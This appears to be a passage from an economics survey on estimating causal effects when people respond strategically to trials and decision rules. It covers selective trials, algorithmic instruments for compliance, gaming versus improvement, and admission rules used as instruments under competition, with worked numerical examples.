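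Valuations reveal less about effort if careless use also helps. Suppose the product adds 10 points when people use it only at home, and another 30 when they also take treated water with them when they go out. A household may offer a high price because it thinks home use is enough. Chassang and colleagues suggest adding a payment that depends on the outcome. If the payment fully compensates a household for illness, the household has no reason to make the extra effort, and the trial measures the 10 points. With a large enough bonus for staying healthy, households that see any benefit in the extra effort will make it, and the effect on them is 40 points.

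If a placebo is available, the experimenter can instead tell people the probability that they received the real product. If that probability is low enough, nobody makes the extra effort, and comparing the real product with the placebo again gives a difference of 10 points.

Selective trials have a statistical drawback. Chassang and colleagues prove that any design that gives people a strict incentive to reveal their valuations must treat those with high valuations more often, so a small trial may treat few people with low valuations. The experimenter can keep everyone's chance of treatment between, say, 45% and 55%, but then no household's answer can change its expected benefit by more than a fifth of the highest possible valuation. With so little at stake, people may not think carefully about their answers.

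Willingness to pay can also reflect wealth more than belief in the product. In that case, the experimenter could ask people how long they would queue for it.

The method can predict the long-run effects of one kind of adaptation, in which people learn how well a treatment works. But it treats each household separately, so it doesn't cover how households affect one another or prices.

### Winning compliance with information

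An experimenter can also account for people who decline a treatment by using an instrument, a variable that changes who takes the treatment but doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. In a randomised evaluation of an American job-training programme, 60% of the workers assigned to training took it, as did about 2% of the control group. If those assigned to training earned $580 a year more on average than the control group, the effect of the training would be 580/(0.60 − 0.02) = $1,000, assuming it is the same for everyone.

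The method fails if nobody follows the assignment, because the denominator is then zero. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) shows how a planner who advises people one at a time can persuade some of the sceptics to follow her advice, because she has seen earlier results and they haven't.

At first, she gives no advice and lets people choose. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that these early results will leave no doubt that the treatment works. If they do, he would expect the treatment to raise his outcome by 4. If they are less clear, he would expect it to lower his outcome by 2. On average he expects to lose 0.8, so he would refuse the treatment.

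The planner then announces a policy. If the early results are overwhelming, she will advise everyone to take the treatment. Otherwise she will advise a random quarter of people to take it and the rest not to. A sceptic advised to take it doesn't know which case applies. There is a 20% chance that the results are overwhelming, and an 80% × 25% = 20% chance that they are unclear and the sceptic is in the random quarter. Given the advice, the two cases are equally likely, so the sceptic expects a gain of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and follows the advice. If the planner always advised everyone to take the treatment, the sceptic would learn nothing from the advice and would refuse.

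When the early results are unclear, the planner can use the random advice as an instrument. Suppose 60% of people are sceptics who follow the advice, and the other 40% take the treatment regardless. If people advised to take it do better by 0.6 on average, dividing by the 0.6 share who follow the advice gives an effect of 1, and the sceptics were too pessimistic. As the planner's estimate improves, she can persuade more people.

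The approach works only if people understand and trust the policy. The planner must also know something about their beliefs and keep the results from them. An ethics committee might not allow a medical trial to withhold results in this way. Ngo and colleagues also assume that each person thinks only about her own outcome and that the treatment effect never changes. The method therefore models how compliance develops but not how the effect changes as agents adapt.

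### Gaming and improvement

Many decision rules depend on characteristics that people can change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) mentions people who open extra credit accounts before applying for a loan and students who switch schools to improve their class rank. Past data may show that people with these characteristics do well, but the relationship can weaken once people acquire them to satisfy the rule.

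In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes the prediction but not the outcome, from improvement, which changes both. They measure improvement as the average outcome after people respond to a rule minus the average outcome without the rule, so improvement is a causal effect of the rule. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule causes improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but only gaming if good programmers just tend to contribute more.

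A rule can cause improvement even when it relies on something that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose study raises skill, and both skill and drilling raise a test score. If study makes drilling easier, doing both may be the easiest way for an applicant to raise her score, and her skill improves. If it doesn't, she will only drill. The analyst therefore has to know how hard each change is for people to make, as well as what it causes.

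Miller and colleagues prove that finding rules that cause improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships between variables, which is often impossible from past data alone. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, point out that a decision-maker can learn more by announcing a series of different rules and observing how people's behavior and outcomes change. A car insurer, for example, could vary its discount for drivers who take a safety course and see whether accidents fall when more people take it.

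*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers a similar case, in which a seller bases prices on buyers' reported characteristics and buyers change what they report to look less willing to pay. If the seller sets prices at random during a test, buyers have no reason to do this, so the seller sees their true characteristics. Once prices depend on the characteristics again, buyers will distort their reports, so the seller still has to allow for this.

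Such data can remain useful even when agents manipulate it. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) models a seller who learns about buyers from how often they interact with one another. If buyers don't know this, the seller earns 12.5% more than without the data. If they know and adjust their behaviour, revenue falls by at most 3.9%. Buyers with low valuations are worse off because the seller no longer serves all of their demand.

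### The decision rule as an instrument

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, use changes in a rule to estimate what a characteristic causes. Suppose a university gives an admission test a weight of ω and announces it in advance. An applicant's score is

x = b + a(ω)

where b is her score without preparation and a(ω) is what she adds by preparing. If each extra point of preparation gains her ω and costs her a, she stops when a = ω. Her later grade at university is

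y = θx + o

where θ is the effect of the score on the grade, and o stands for everything else, including her background. The university wants to know θ.

An ordinary regression of grades on scores estimates

cov(x, y)/var(x) = θ + cov(x, o)/var(x)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. If students from better-off families score higher without preparation and also get better grades for other reasons, cov(x, o) is positive and the regression overstates θ.

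Now suppose the university tosses a coin each year to choose ω. The weight is then unrelated to applicants' backgrounds, so cov(ω, o) = 0. The second equation gives cov(ω, y) = θcov(ω, x), and therefore

θ = cov(ω, y)/cov(ω, x)

In the example below, θ is 0.5. Half of the applicants have b = 4 and o = 0, and the better-off half have b = 6 and o = 2.

| Weight ω | Background | Score x | Grade y |
|---|---|---|---|
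| 1 | Less well-off | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | Better-off | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | Less well-off | 6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Better-off | 8 | 6.0 |

The ordinary regression gives an estimate of 1.3. When the weight rises from 1 to 2, the average score rises by 1 and the average grade by 0.5, so the instrumental estimate is 0.5, which equals the true effect.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on data from 1,000 real students. They assumed that scores on the SAT, an American admission test, have no effect on university grades. The ordinary regression still estimated that an extra 100 points raises the grade average by about 0.05, while the instrumental estimate approached zero as the number of applicants grew. The simulated applicants behaved exactly as the model assumes. Harris and colleagues caution that anyone using the method must first check whether real applicants know the rule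 and respond to it as the model assumes.

The method works even when applicants change what the rule measures, and it makes use of their efforts. It estimates the effect of the score itself, but not how applicants' responses to a new rule change over the years.

### Competition between applicants

The method depends on the exclusion restriction, which says that the rule affects an applicant's outcome only through the characteristics the analyst measures. This can fail even with a single applicant. If preparing for the test leaves her less time to read, and this lowers her grade by 0.3 for each point of weight on the test, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Shavit and colleagues allow for such hidden effects in their model, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not a valid instrument in that setting.

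Competition violates the restriction because the rule also changes what other applicants do. Suppose the university grades students relative to their year, with y = 0.5x − 0.5x̄ + o, where x̄ is the year's average score. When the weight rises for everyone, all scores rise together and grades don't change. The instrumental estimate is zero, although a student who raised only her own score would gain 0.5 for each point. If the university instead chose each applicant's weight at random, all applicants would face nearly the same average score and the estimate would be 0.5. The first estimate is the effect of raising everyone's score by a point, and the second is the direct effect of raising one student's score by a point.

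Limited places cause another problem, because the university sees grades only for the students it admits. Suppose a higher weight on the test raises the share of better-off students among those admitted from half to three quarters. The average score of admitted students then rises from 6 to 7.5 and their average grade from 4 to 5.25, so the estimate is 1.25/1.5 = 0.83 instead of 0.5.

*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing years in which the university multiplies the weights on all characteristics by the same number. If everyone responds to the rule by the same amount, the ranking of applicants and the mix of admitted students stay the same. In the example, the average score then rises from 6 to 7 and the average grade from 4 to 4.5, which gives the correct answer.

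When several universities compete for the same applicants, one university can't make this correction alone. Applicants prepare for all the universities' rules at once, and where they enrol depends on which other universities admit them. Vo and colleagues show that the universities can recover the true effects if they all rescale their weights in the same years, and suggest that a regulator could coordinate this.

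When agents compete, a new rule may also take years to show its full effect. *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) models a college that admits a fixed share of applicants each year, so its entry threshold depends on how hard they all work. Applicants decide how much to prepare based on last year's threshold. For example, if each year's threshold is 40 points plus half of last year's, a threshold that starts at 60 rises to 70, 75 and 77.5, and settles at 80. A college that evaluated its new admission rule after one year would see a threshold and a mix of students that differ from the long-run ones.

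Sahoo and Wager's method estimates how a small change in a college's admission rule would affect outcomes once the admission threshold has settled. The college makes small random changes to the weights and the threshold that each applicant faces, much as Munro and colleagues do with prices. It then uses regressions to estimate how applicants respond to the rule and to the threshold, and combines these responses to estimate the effect after the threshold has adjusted. The college can improve its rule by repeating this in small steps.

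This method addresses long-run effects directly, but only if there are many applicants, the market settles at a single threshold, and applicants consider only last year's threshold. Sahoo and Wager tested it in simulations and on partly simulated data from a survey of American students that began in 1988, so we don't know how well it works with real applicants who adapt to a rule over several years.
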